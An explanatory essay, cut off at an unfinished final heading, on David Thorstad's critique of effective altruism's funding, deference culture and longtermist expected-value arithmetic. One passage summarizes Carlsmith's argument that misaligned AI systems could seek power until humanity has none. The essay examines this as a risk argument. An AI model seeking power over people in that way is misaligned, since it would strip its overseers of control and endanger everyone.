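# David Thorstad's critique of effective altruism's funding, beliefs and focus on AI risk

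## Who David Thorstad is and what the critique claims

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. He mostly criticizes the shift in many effective altruists' attention, over roughly a decade, from malaria and poverty to existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential), especially the risk that artificial intelligence could cause such a catastrophe. Thorstad thinks the case for this shift is weak, and that large donors and deference to insiders helped bring it about. He shares much of the moral philosophy that persuaded people to make the shift, which is unusual among the movement's critics.

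### Career and writings

Thorstad finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2020 and went to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with ties to effective altruism. His contract committed half of his time to longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of the present. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that he admired the work on poverty and global health around him, but saw the turn to longtermism as a step toward something "less impactful and less supported by evidence". He moved to Vanderbilt in 2023.

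By then he had a blog, which he started around the end of 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism*. He soon regretted the title. Thorstad (2023), in *Blog update*, explained that the name "hit much harder" than he had intended and overlapped with online talk he wanted nothing to do with, so he changed it to *Reflective Altruism*. The posts are grouped into long series. "Exaggerating the risks" examines published estimates of the danger from climate change, AI and pandemics. "Billionaire philanthropy" is about donors, and "Epistemics" is named after the movement's word for the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion in a community. Other series summarize his academic papers or discuss sexual misconduct and race science in and around the movement, and a recent one, "Getting it right", consists of praise.

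Thorstad himself ranked his papers first. He reports in *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024) that by the end of 2024 he had written five papers on longtermism and published four, including one in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. He and two colleagues also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a large open-access volume that includes both supporters and critics of the view. It opens with the best-known defence of longtermism, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

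His own book, *Beyond Longtermism*, was still in progress according to the latest public information. Vanderbilt University's announcement of a workshop on the manuscript described the book as the first scholarly monograph to weigh longtermism systematically against shorter-term alternatives. In October 2025 Thorstad told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he was combining his papers into the book. He said that most objectors look for one fatal flaw in longtermism, which requires a very strong premise. He would rather make many ordinary objections that most readers can accept.

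Effective altruists have paid for a good part of this work. Their money funded most of the Oxford post, and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on Silicon Valley wealth, supported his research on AI. When he asked Manifund, another funder close to the movement, to fund the blog, it gave him twice the amount he requested within a day. In *Getting it right*, Thorstad (2026) counts at least 115 posts about his work on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and says that few groups do as much to encourage their own critics. This attention does not mean his arguments have been answered. Years after the first of them appeared, Mathers (2025) posted *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* on the same forum.

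### From malaria to AI

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, but one of the movement's best-known organizations, the charity evaluator GiveWell, began in 2007. GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, such as those that prevent malaria or give parents incentives to vaccinate their children. Thorstad divides what followed into waves: an early one focused on global health, poverty and animals, a longtermist one that took over much of the agenda between about 2020 and 2022, and a narrowing to AI around 2024. The older work continued throughout, and Pierson and Gibert note that most of the movement's funding still went to global health and wellbeing as of 2022, even though most members now rate a longtermist cause as their highest priority.

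The usual argument for the move comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

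A typical mammalian species would have some 200,000 years left in our position, and the Earth may stay habitable for far longer. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical number of people who could live in that time. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to quantify this, gave a deliberately cautious estimate. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, that makes 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. If some project lowers the chance of losing all this by a millionth of one percent, or 10^-8, its expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability) is 10^16 × 10^-8, or a hundred million lives. Thorstad estimates that the best health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so doing as much good with bed nets would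 cost $500 billion.

In the argument, AI is the most likely way to lose the future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) works from a version by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which has the following steps. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act with great power, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the goals we want will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, their power will grow until humanity has none, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier steps, then multiplies these to get the probability of the conclusion.

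The remaining ingredient is tractability. There must be something that money and talent can do about the danger, such as technical research or lobbying for regulation. The whole argument then fits in one line:

expected gain = p × f × V

Here p is the probability that AI destroys humanity's future, f is the fraction of p that a given piece of work removes, and V is the value of that future. Because V is so large, the product can be enormous even when f is tiny.

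### What Thorstad accepts and what he rejects

Many philosophers get off at the start of this argument. They deny that we have any reason to create happy people, or that morality is a matter of adding up benefits. Thorstad mostly leaves those exits alone. In 2023 Thorstad listed the views that he accepts or finds sympathetic:

- *Consequentialism*: what makes an action right is the value of its consequences.
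- *Totalism*: one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, so additional happy people make the world better.
- *Expected value maximization*: under uncertainty, choose the option with the highest expected value.
- *Fanaticism*: for any sure, modest good and any probability, however tiny, there is some prize so large that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure thing.

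The last is a technical term and isn't meant as an insult. Expected value maximization implies it if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

He has since become less sure of it. "I'm not clear where I stand on fanaticism," he told Haimes in 2025, and he explained why it is hard to avoid. If value has a ceiling and a world of ten billion people is already halfway there, then no number of further people can add more value than the first ten billion did, which looks arbitrary. He thinks the alternative of ignoring very small probabilities is roughly right, but hard to state without creating new problems. His main arguments do not need fanaticism to be false.

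When he arrived in Oxford in 2020, he recalls, people there widely thought that this package of views led almost inevitably to longtermism. In his research, he tries to show that it doesn't. "I am a consequentialist, but I'm not a longtermist," he told Pierson and Gibert. This makes his critique internal. He already agrees that future people matter morally, so longtermists can't answer him by defending that claim. He disagrees with them about probabilities, population forecasts and what anyone can change.

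Thorstad rejects the claims that improving the far future is the most important thing we can do now and that existential risk is currently high. He objects less to the weaker claim that the future matters a good deal. He does not think all longtermist projects are useless, and he credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID. But preventing pandemics can be worthwhile without being the best use of the money, and much of the longtermist case that it is the best use depends on the far future.

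He goes further about AI, arguing that the focus on extinction has done harm, partly by provoking a backlash against regulation that might have dealt with fraud or deepfake pornography. Pierson doubted this in the interview, pointing to the many jobs and grants in AI ethics that have nothing to do with extinction. Thorstad replied that work on one topic could still hinder work on the other, even if there is plenty of both. That is fair, but his own claim about backlash still rests on a few episodes and the impressions of academics in the field.

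His strategy against the large numbers is "shedding zeros". Longtermists often say that their projects are better than the alternatives by ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. When they face a single objection, they reply that their projects would still be better even if it were right. For example, if the chance of a huge future population is only one in a hundred million, their estimate loses eight zeros but still exceeds the alternatives. Thorstad argues that they cannot give this reply to every objection, because the losses add up and eventually eliminate the advantage.

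The strategy is good, but it could fail in two ways. First, some estimates of the future population run to 10^40, so the expected value of protecting the future could stay large even after many objections reduce it. Thorstad's earlier sympathy for fanaticism makes this harder to answer, since a fanatic can't dismiss a small chance of so large a benefit. Second, the reductions may overlap. If a benevolent superintelligence would both fill the galaxy with people and keep them safe, then a longtermist who gives that scenario a small probability should apply that probability once, not once for the large population and again for the safety.

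### Three separable claims

The critique contains three claims, and it helps to keep them apart.

The *value claim* is that reducing extinction risk is worth far less than its defenders suppose. In terms of the formula, this is because V is much smaller than 10^16 lives or because a meaningful reduction in risk is much harder to achieve. Thorstad's best-known argument for this claim is that if risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is less to save. He does not believe that risk is high, but is showing those who do what follows from their view.

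The *probability claim* is that estimates of existential risk, and of AI risk in particular, are too high. This is an attack on p.

The *social claim* is that money and deference (adopting another person's view instead of using one's own judgment) help explain why so many people in the movement believe otherwise. Thorstad (2023) first made this claim in *Epistemics*, where he also named publication practices as a cause. He warned that he was offering "only sketches", not a full defence.

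Thorstad has not argued for all three claims to the same standard. He defends the value claim in peer-reviewed papers. For the probability claim, he has published journal articles on a couple of arguments about AI, but he makes most of the case on his blog because, he says, the people he is answering never put their estimates in a form that academic journals would publish replies to. He makes the social claim almost entirely in blog posts and interviews. He considers much of his academic work significantly better than his blogging.

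Thorstad needs both his value claim and his probability claim to justify moving the movement's money away from AI, as some invented numbers in the formula show. Suppose he is right only about probability, the risk from AI is one in ten thousand, and a project removes a ten-thousandth of that risk. With 10^16 lives at stake, the project still saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Now suppose he is right only about value, so that we count only the eight billion people now alive, and the risk is one in ten. The same project saves 80,000 lives in expectation and is a better buy than bed nets at any price below $400 million. Some people now argue for AI safety this way, without longtermism. If he is right about both, the project saves only 80 lives in expectation, worth about $400,000 at the bed-net rate.

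The social claim does not follow from either of them. Thorstad's own account of Oxford in 2020 contains an innocent explanation for the mistake: Bostrom's arithmetic looked decisive, and consequentialists saw no way around it. When Pierson and Gibert asked him why the movement had changed, he began with the argument from the size of the future, which he called "decent". He then turned to sociology and to the movement's roots in transhumanism, a tradition that hopes to transform humanity through technology.

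Showing that a belief has a social cause also does not show that it is false. Smoking causes cancer, even though health charities and governments have paid for a great deal of the research on it. But a social cause can weaken one kind of evidence. An outsider may reasonably take AI risk more seriously on learning that hundreds of clever people work on it full-time. That number should count for less if many of them are there because that is where the jobs were, or hold their view because someone they admire holds it, though this would not make the arguments themselves any better or worse. Thorstad acknowledged to Haimes that arguments matter too, but said that "money doesn't always move in lockstep with arguments". Whether the money followed the arguments in this case depends on who paid for what, and on whether people changed their minds before or after the money arrived.

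## How donors and deference shape belief about AI risk

### What research money buys

Thorstad objects to effective altruism's money mostly because of its effect on research. In *Epistemics (Part 1)*, the first post in the series, he notes that donors have pledged billions of dollars to effective altruism (at one point tens of billions) and argues that spending on this scale distorts scholarship in three ways.

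Donors have paid for research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, symposia at major machine learning conferences, and $100,000 in prizes for the papers at a single symposium. Thorstad thinks the prestige this money buys makes a movement that relies largely on blogs and forum posts look more scholarly than it is.

Money also affects which topics people study. Research jobs with no teaching are attractive, so someone who would rather work on another subject may take one at an institute devoted to existential risk. AI safety then becomes a higher research priority even if few scholars think it is the most serious topic.

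Funding affects which opinions get published. Some scholars may try to please a funder, but the published literature can be biased even when every scholar is sincere. If funders look for work that appeals to them and pay for more of it, the literature will shift toward their views.

Thorstad gives examples of the spending but doesn't measure its effects. His own career may be the best evidence that funding changes what researchers study, since he took up longtermism because his Oxford job required it. It is also evidence against the claim that funding changes what they believe, because the movement kept funding him when he argued against longtermism. But one philosopher is a small sample, and a funder can support one good critic while hiring many believers.

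Thorstad's other example is a $1.5 million prize for short arguments about the risks from AI. This is probably the contest that the FTX Future Fund, a foundation backed by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, announced in 2022. The fund reserved the largest awards for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger, upward or downward. Such a contest draws people to the topic, but it is a poor way to buy agreement with the fund's views.

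All of this is tiny compared with industry spending. Haimes put total spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, against $150 billion of private investment in AI. Thorstad replied that the movement has nevertheless taken over the term "AI safety". He said the term ought to cover the military use of AI and the mass theft of information by foreign governments, but money and research under that name have concentrated on extinction, and work on the other risks has a harder time attracting either. That seems plausible to me only for universities, where a grant that would be negligible to Google can support a whole department.

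### Donor discretion

In his series on billionaire philanthropy, Thorstad asks who should get to make these choices. The early posts cover democracy, donors' motives, the sources of their wealth and extravagant spending. The seventh, which Jacobine (2024) shared on the EA Forum as *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)*, is about donor discretion, the freedom of wealthy donors to decide what is worth funding. Effective altruists are in theory meant to fund whatever the evidence favours, but Thorstad says a few people control much of the money: until recently Bankman-Fried, and now Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

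Thorstad draws on two historical comparisons, the Christianization of Roman philanthropy and the American Gilded Age, to suggest that donors bring two biases. They find it hard to criticize the system that made them rich, and they favour the views and practices that worked in their own industries, even when they turn to very different problems. In the opening post on epistemics, he had said that effective altruists may have imported a taste for long shots, quantification and technological solutions from Silicon Valley.

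This could apply to AI, because a person who made a fortune from software may overrate the power of software and the value of a bet that will probably fail. But the same outlook would also lead donors to value GiveWell's spreadsheets, which Thorstad admires, so a taste for numbers can't explain why money moved from causes with good numbers to causes without them.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected to Thorstad's use of the first bias to explain why effective altruists were so unsympathetic to the "institutional critique", which faults them for leaving unjust political and economic systems alone. Thorstad acknowledged that many of them had answered that critique in detail, but he thought their social and financial position might have influenced their answers. Chappell replied that critics should say which reforms would do good, and why, before accusing anyone of bias. To show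 how easy such accusations are to make, he made one up about Thorstad, saying that a humanities professor with left-wing colleagues would find it very hard to admit that billionaires do any good.

Jason, a commenter, answered that philosophers put their whole argument on the page, whereas foundations often rely on private information. Outsiders can't check a donor's reasoning in the same way, so they have more reason to care about conflicts of interest. Another commenter, David Mathers, guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz had pulled the movement to the left on several issues. Their foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded work against mass incarceration when the community had little interest in it.

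I think Chappell's objection is right about the institutional critique, where Thorstad attributes a motive to his opponents before he proposes a reform. The objection has much less force on AI, because Thorstad has argued at length against the view itself.

### Deference and standards of evidence

Most of the epistemics series is about whom effective altruists trust and what they accept as evidence. Anyone can post on the EA Forum, but the community reads and believes a few celebrities far more than it does anyone else. Thorstad's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has said that humanity has lost the fight against AI and should aim to die with dignity. Thorstad asks whether someone with a record of bold, mistaken predictions deserves so much respect.

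Part 6 of *Epistemics* describes one such case. Yudkowsky claimed that Japan's central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars by keeping money too tight, and that he could tell this from reading economics blogs. As confirmation, he cited real GDP growth of 2.3% just after the bank changed course in 2013, following what he said was a downward trend. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures and found no earlier decline apart from the Great Recession, and no clear change in the trend after the new policy. Even Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions" was excessive.

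The post's other case is Robin Hanson, an economist who gives substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve amazing devices from secret groups, on Earth or elsewhere. Hanson dismisses the usual explanation, that the observers were mistaken, in a few sentences. Thorstad draws the lesson that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he asks whether effective altruists have it for their claims about extinction and explosive growth in AI.

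Neither example is about AI. Sumner believed that looser money had raised Japan's output, so Yudkowsky may well have been right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size. Hanson is an even odder choice, since he has argued against Yudkowsky about AI for years. Still, the Japanese case is a good reason not to accept an estimate of AI risk just because Yudkowsky holds it.

Thorstad complains more generally that effective altruists publish much of their influential work as blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports, often without peer review. Journals send papers to anonymous specialists who can block them or demand changes. When a foundation does commission reviews, he says, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook, have published little, and can't stop the report from appearing. Open Philanthropy used to ask academics to review some of its better-known reports, but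 Thorstad recalls that it did not always act on unenthusiastic reviews.

These works also tend to cite one another. If ten posts rely on the same report, a reader may think there are ten independent sources when there is one. Thorstad admits that his blog, too, is largely unvetted.

Thorstad's criticism of how effective altruists use cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a project does per dollar, bears more directly on their turn to AI. Effective altruists used to dismiss political campaigns because nobody had produced a detailed estimate for them. A few years later, some of the same people were promoting longtermist projects with no such estimate, or a very thin one. Thorstad asked what new arguments had persuaded them to relax the standard. Without an answer, he wrote, critics may suspect that the explanation is "sociological rather than philosophical".

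One forum user, smountjoy (2023), admitted in *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis* to switching in this way. The user's best explanation was an honest reassessment of the arguments, but the user also wrote that "the whole situation smells like motivated reasoning". The user also recalled a more practical explanation from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who said he began with a narrow focus because that was tractable and broadened it as he learned more.

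Another innocent explanation is that a careful estimate can seem unnecessary when a project might save 10^16 lives, because the project would look worthwhile even if the estimate were far off. But this reasoning holds only if the project is more likely to help than to harm. A commenter on smountjoy's post pointed out that AI safety work can backfire, for example by speeding up the development of more capable systems. Donors therefore need some analysis to know whether the effect is positive.

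### A defence from inside the movement

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks the movement forms its beliefs well. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026) is a general defence that addresses the same worry without mentioning Thorstad. Its author used to wonder whether effective altruists had adopted some ideas because they were catchy rather than accurate. He grew more confident after getting to know the movement's leaders, especially once he began working for Forethought, a research organization. William MacAskill kept raising strong objections that the blogger had missed, and the philosopher Toby Ord struck him as similarly brilliant. The blogger now advises readers to treat what either of them says in a talk as the considered view of an expert.

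He also judges the movement by its results. Effective altruists warned about pandemics before COVID and expected AI to be a big deal when most people were sceptical. They reject the popular claim that AI uses alarming amounts of water, even though people who worry about AI have an obvious motive to believe it.

The water example is good evidence, because a movement that believed whatever suited its cause would have believed the claim about water too. The prediction about AI is also some evidence, and those who laughed at it were wrong. But AI can transform the world without destroying humanity, and Thorstad's dispute with the movement is mainly about the risk of destruction. Bentham's Bulldog also counts the acceptance of longtermism as a success, but that argument will persuade only people who already think longtermism is true.

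His testimony about the leaders is harder to use as evidence, because people who join a group and come to admire its leaders will say much the same thing whether the leaders are wise or only impressive. On the other hand, *Ingroup deference*, another post on the forum, notes that it may take years of close contact to learn how good a group is at acquiring information. So insiders could be right to defer even if they can't prove it to Thorstad. Bentham's Bulldog himself concedes, and Thorstad would presumably agree, that many effective altruists hold with extreme confidence implausible beliefs from the rationalist community, the online movement around Yudkowsky.

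### What philosophers think of the arguments

Thorstad says that most academics have a much lower opinion of these arguments than he does. In the comments on the 2025 post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he reported that leading journals most often reject his critical papers because editors or referees consider the views he criticizes too poor to deserve a reply. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking AI, complaining of "silly napkin-math" and "speculative metaphysics" and worrying that even a critical paper could make the arguments look like legitimate science.

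Mathers doubted that the contempt was so widespread. He wrote that Nick Bostrom has more citations than almost any referee Thorstad will have met, and that leading journals publish longtermist moral philosophy all the time. One of Thorstad's own targets, David Chalmers, is among the most distinguished analytic philosophers. Chalmers has written in support of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that machine intelligence will improve at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. Top journals have also published Thorstad's critiques, so some editors must think the views are worth refuting.

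Thorstad and Mathers agree at least about Chalmers and Bostrom. Thorstad told Haimes that he wrote about the singularity because these two excellent philosophers had taken it up. But citations and fame don't show that most philosophers accept the arguments, and Mathers admitted that he had no experience with the referees in question.

The editor's letter is also a problem for Thorstad's advice about peer review. If some editors dislike the subject so much that they reject even a critique of it, defenders of the arguments may fail to publish in those journals for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their work.

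### Whether the money came first

Thorstad's strongest claim about donors is that their money, rather than scholars' judgment, put existential risk and AI safety at the top of research agendas. In the post making that claim and his later ones on extraordinary claims and small probabilities, he does not say that donors caused the movement's turn to AI. Speaking with Haimes, he described the opposite order, in which arguments about AI risk had led effective altruists and similar movements to shift hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from saving lives now.

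The history mostly fits this. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2000, and Bostrom was writing about extinction and superintelligent machines by 2003. The institute's early donors included technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but the sums were small by later standards. In 2012 GiveWell's Karnofsky published a long explanation of why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, when GiveWell was already working with Tuna and Moskovitz.

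Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew out of that partnership, with Karnofsky in charge, and began making grants on AI in 2015. He set out his reasons in 2016. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within twenty years, thought the possible harm was very serious, and believed that few other philanthropists were working on it. So the movement's largest donors relied on an adviser for their concern about AI rather than inventing it themselves. He had earlier been sceptical of the main organization working on it, and it is harder to say whether arguments or the people around him changed his mind.

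Money could still have spread the belief once the donors held it. Pierson and Gibert report that the share of effective altruists who favour longtermist causes has grown since 2015, and that Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, rose by 700% between 2019 and 2022. Opinion was therefore moving before the large increase in funding, but not before the first grants. This timing is consistent with money amplifying an existing trend, but also with donors and members responding to the same arguments.

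AI safety funding may influence members' beliefs more than global health funding does, even though it is smaller, because it mostly pays salaries, often to members. Money for bed nets mostly leaves the movement. By Haimes's tally, Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024 and $280 million to global health and wellbeing. These totals would count against Thorstad if his claim were that members simply believe whatever their donors pay for, since more members should then put malaria first. But global health could receive twice as much and still offer an ambitious graduate fewer jobs. Asking individual members when they became worried about AI, and whether they had already applied for a job or grant in the field, would be more informative than comparing the totals.

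Future donors may strengthen Thorstad's argument. The co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge can't explain why effective altruism first turned to AI, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and Thorstad's argument does not rest on it. But if much of the money goes to AI safety, the field will depend on people who got rich by building the technology it studies. They may take the danger very seriously, but it would be harder for them to accept that nobody should build such systems. A researcher who thinks so might hesitate to say it in a grant application.

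## Whether preventing extinction has astronomical value

Bostrom's arithmetic makes preventing extinction seem worth almost any amount of money. But it depends on the assumption that if humanity avoids a catastrophe now, it will go on to enjoy the whole of a very long future. Thorstad challenged that assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and published a revised version of the paper in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*.

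The paper is about two beliefs that many longtermists hold together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, for example 20%. Toby Ord estimates it at one in six. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that reducing existential risk has enormous expected value, far above that of other good works. Thorstad argues that pessimism makes the thesis much harder to defend. It is natural to expect the opposite, because we usually do more about likely dangers than unlikely ones.

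### The simple model

Thorstad starts with a model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, that humanity dies out. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v times the chance of surviving one century, plus v times the chance of surviving two, and so on:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

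At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises our chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. So the project is worth

fr × v/r = fv

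and the level of risk has dropped out. Take a project that cuts the risk by 10%. If the risk is 20%, our chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk is 0.1%, our chance of survival rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but survival is worth 1,000v, and the gain is again 0.1v.

Pessimism does even less to support reducing risk if we compare cuts of equal absolute size instead of equal proportion. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, and 0.5v when it is 2%. So it doesn't help a pessimist to object that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is a much bigger achievement than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

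On this model, even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v, which is far below Bostrom's figures but still large. A century with eight billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so removing a ten-thousandth of this century's risk would be worth 80 million years of life. At $100 per year of life, Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities, that project would be more cost-effective than bed nets if it cost less than $8 billion. The model removes the enormous advantage longtermists claim for preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that bed nets are a better use of money.

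### What happens if the future gets better

Future centuries may well be better than ours, or have more people in them. If value grows linearly, so that the Nth century is worth N times v, the value of cutting the risk becomes fv/r. The 10% cut is then worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 100v when it is 0.1%, so the pessimist has less reason to work on the problem. Faster growth raises both figures but widens the gap between them. At 20% risk, the same cut is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of time and 60.5v if it grows with the cube.

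Longer-lasting projects don't have astronomical value on the pessimist's view either. If the risk starts at 20% per century and value doesn't grow, cutting the risk in every century by 10% is worth only five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45v.

Thorstad doubts that even cubic growth is realistic. It would suit a civilization that spreads through space in every direction for many centuries, whereas demographers expect the human population to shrink. But his examples leave out the possibility, which many people worried about AI take seriously, that value could explode within a century or two and then level off. Muñoz Morán extended the model to cover this case in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for the research organization Rethink Priorities. The report works in years rather than centuries and considers a project that cuts extinction risk by 0.01% for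 a single year. If risk and value both stay constant, the project is worth less than an hour of the world at its present value. If risk stays constant but value explodes and levels off, the project is worth 36 years, or about 360,000 times as much. The exact number depends on how high value rises and how soon it levels off, but the result shows that such a project can be worth a lot even when risk is constant.

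### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best option is to say that the danger will pass. The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the perils last N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk then falls to q per century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

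fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, times the value of the safe future that follows. With r at 20% and q at 0.01%, that safe future is worth 9,999v. The project is worth about 1,600fv if the perils last two centuries, 269fv if they last ten, and 1.04fv if they last fifty. These are the paper's figures for a 10% cut, again with a risk of 20% during the perils:

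| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other must get through a whole year, will almost certainly die first, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

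### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so they need some reason to expect the risk to fall. Thorstad considers three possible reasons.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that they don't say how this would happen or why it would make us so much safer. He considers unity as one possible explanation. A united world would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single country cares mainly about its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make any of them care at most twenty times as much. That is far less than the factor of 2,000 by which risk would have to fall to go from 20% to 0.01%.

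The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more precise argument. As a society gets richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it should spend a larger share of its income on safety. In his model, existential risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that consumption causes the risk in the model, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends the optimal amount on safety, but pessimists say it doesn't.

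Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Pessimists are much more worried about engineered pandemics and hostile AI, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against an AI that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably millennia away, too late to reduce risk as soon as the hypothesis requires.

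Some longtermists think that a superintelligent system with the right goals could manage every other danger and keep humanity safe for good. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but does not answer it, because it raises too many questions to settle in the paper. When he presented the paper on the EA Forum, he acknowledged that this argument becomes more important if the others fail.

This is a big gap, because the people he most wants to persuade are the most likely to believe that argument. If an AI could be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity, a friendly one could presumably stop terrorists and rival AIs. The argument has difficulties, since the friendly AI would have to keep its goals and its advantage for perhaps a million years. But Thorstad needs to show that this is extremely unlikely, and he doesn't try to in the paper.

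Carl Shulman, a longtime existential risk researcher, replied to Thorstad on the forum with several reasons to expect safety. Cheap sensors and sterilization could stop pandemics, local factories could help societies recover from disasters, and AI could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for as long as anyone wanted. He thinks that if civilization survives, it will more likely than not reach a stable, safe state within a few centuries. Some of these reasons are speculative, but they work together, and Thorstad responds to arguments one at a time.

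### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad looked for errors in published estimates of the value of preventing extinction. He says that longtermists often confuse two kinds of risk, ignore other dangers, and overlook how populations behave.

The confusion is between the risk in each century and the *cumulative* risk, which is the chance that extinction happens at some point over a long period. Bostrom imagines lowering by 10^-8 the chance that we lose a billion years of future. This change is much larger than it sounds, because a billion years is ten million centuries, and even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century. Pessimists think the present risk is roughly a hundred thousand times higher. We may be able to reduce the risk in our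 own century, but we can't do much about the risk a million years from now.

Thorstad illustrates the neglect of other dangers with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If that risk is 2% per century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. The figure is low because they assume that humanity will survive for a million years if it avoids such a catastrophe. When Thorstad adds enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If he also assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, rather than in every century, the cost rises to $250, which is above his $100 benchmark for global health.

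Finally, longtermists should ask how many people there are likely to be, but they tend to ask how many the Earth or the galaxy could support. William MacAskill illustrates the future with stick figures that each stand for ten billion people, and he counts five million figures still to come if humanity lasts another 500 million years. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, which is two or three of MacAskill's stick figures.

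The corrections for cumulative and background risk both depend on the danger continuing. If the risk instead falls to almost nothing after this century, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds, then cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 raises humanity's chance of a billion-year future by almost 10^-8, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right. Thorstad mostly leaves that hypothesis out of this paper, so these two corrections add little to his case against someone who believes it.

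The point about population is separate, because even a safe future isn't worth much if hardly anyone lives in it. But it is hard to be confident about birth rates many centuries from now, and even a 1% chance that MacAskill's number is right makes the expected number of future people 500 trillion. Thorstad also notes that digital minds might multiply much faster than humans, which would make AI more important to the long-term future.

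### Whether a 1% chance is enough

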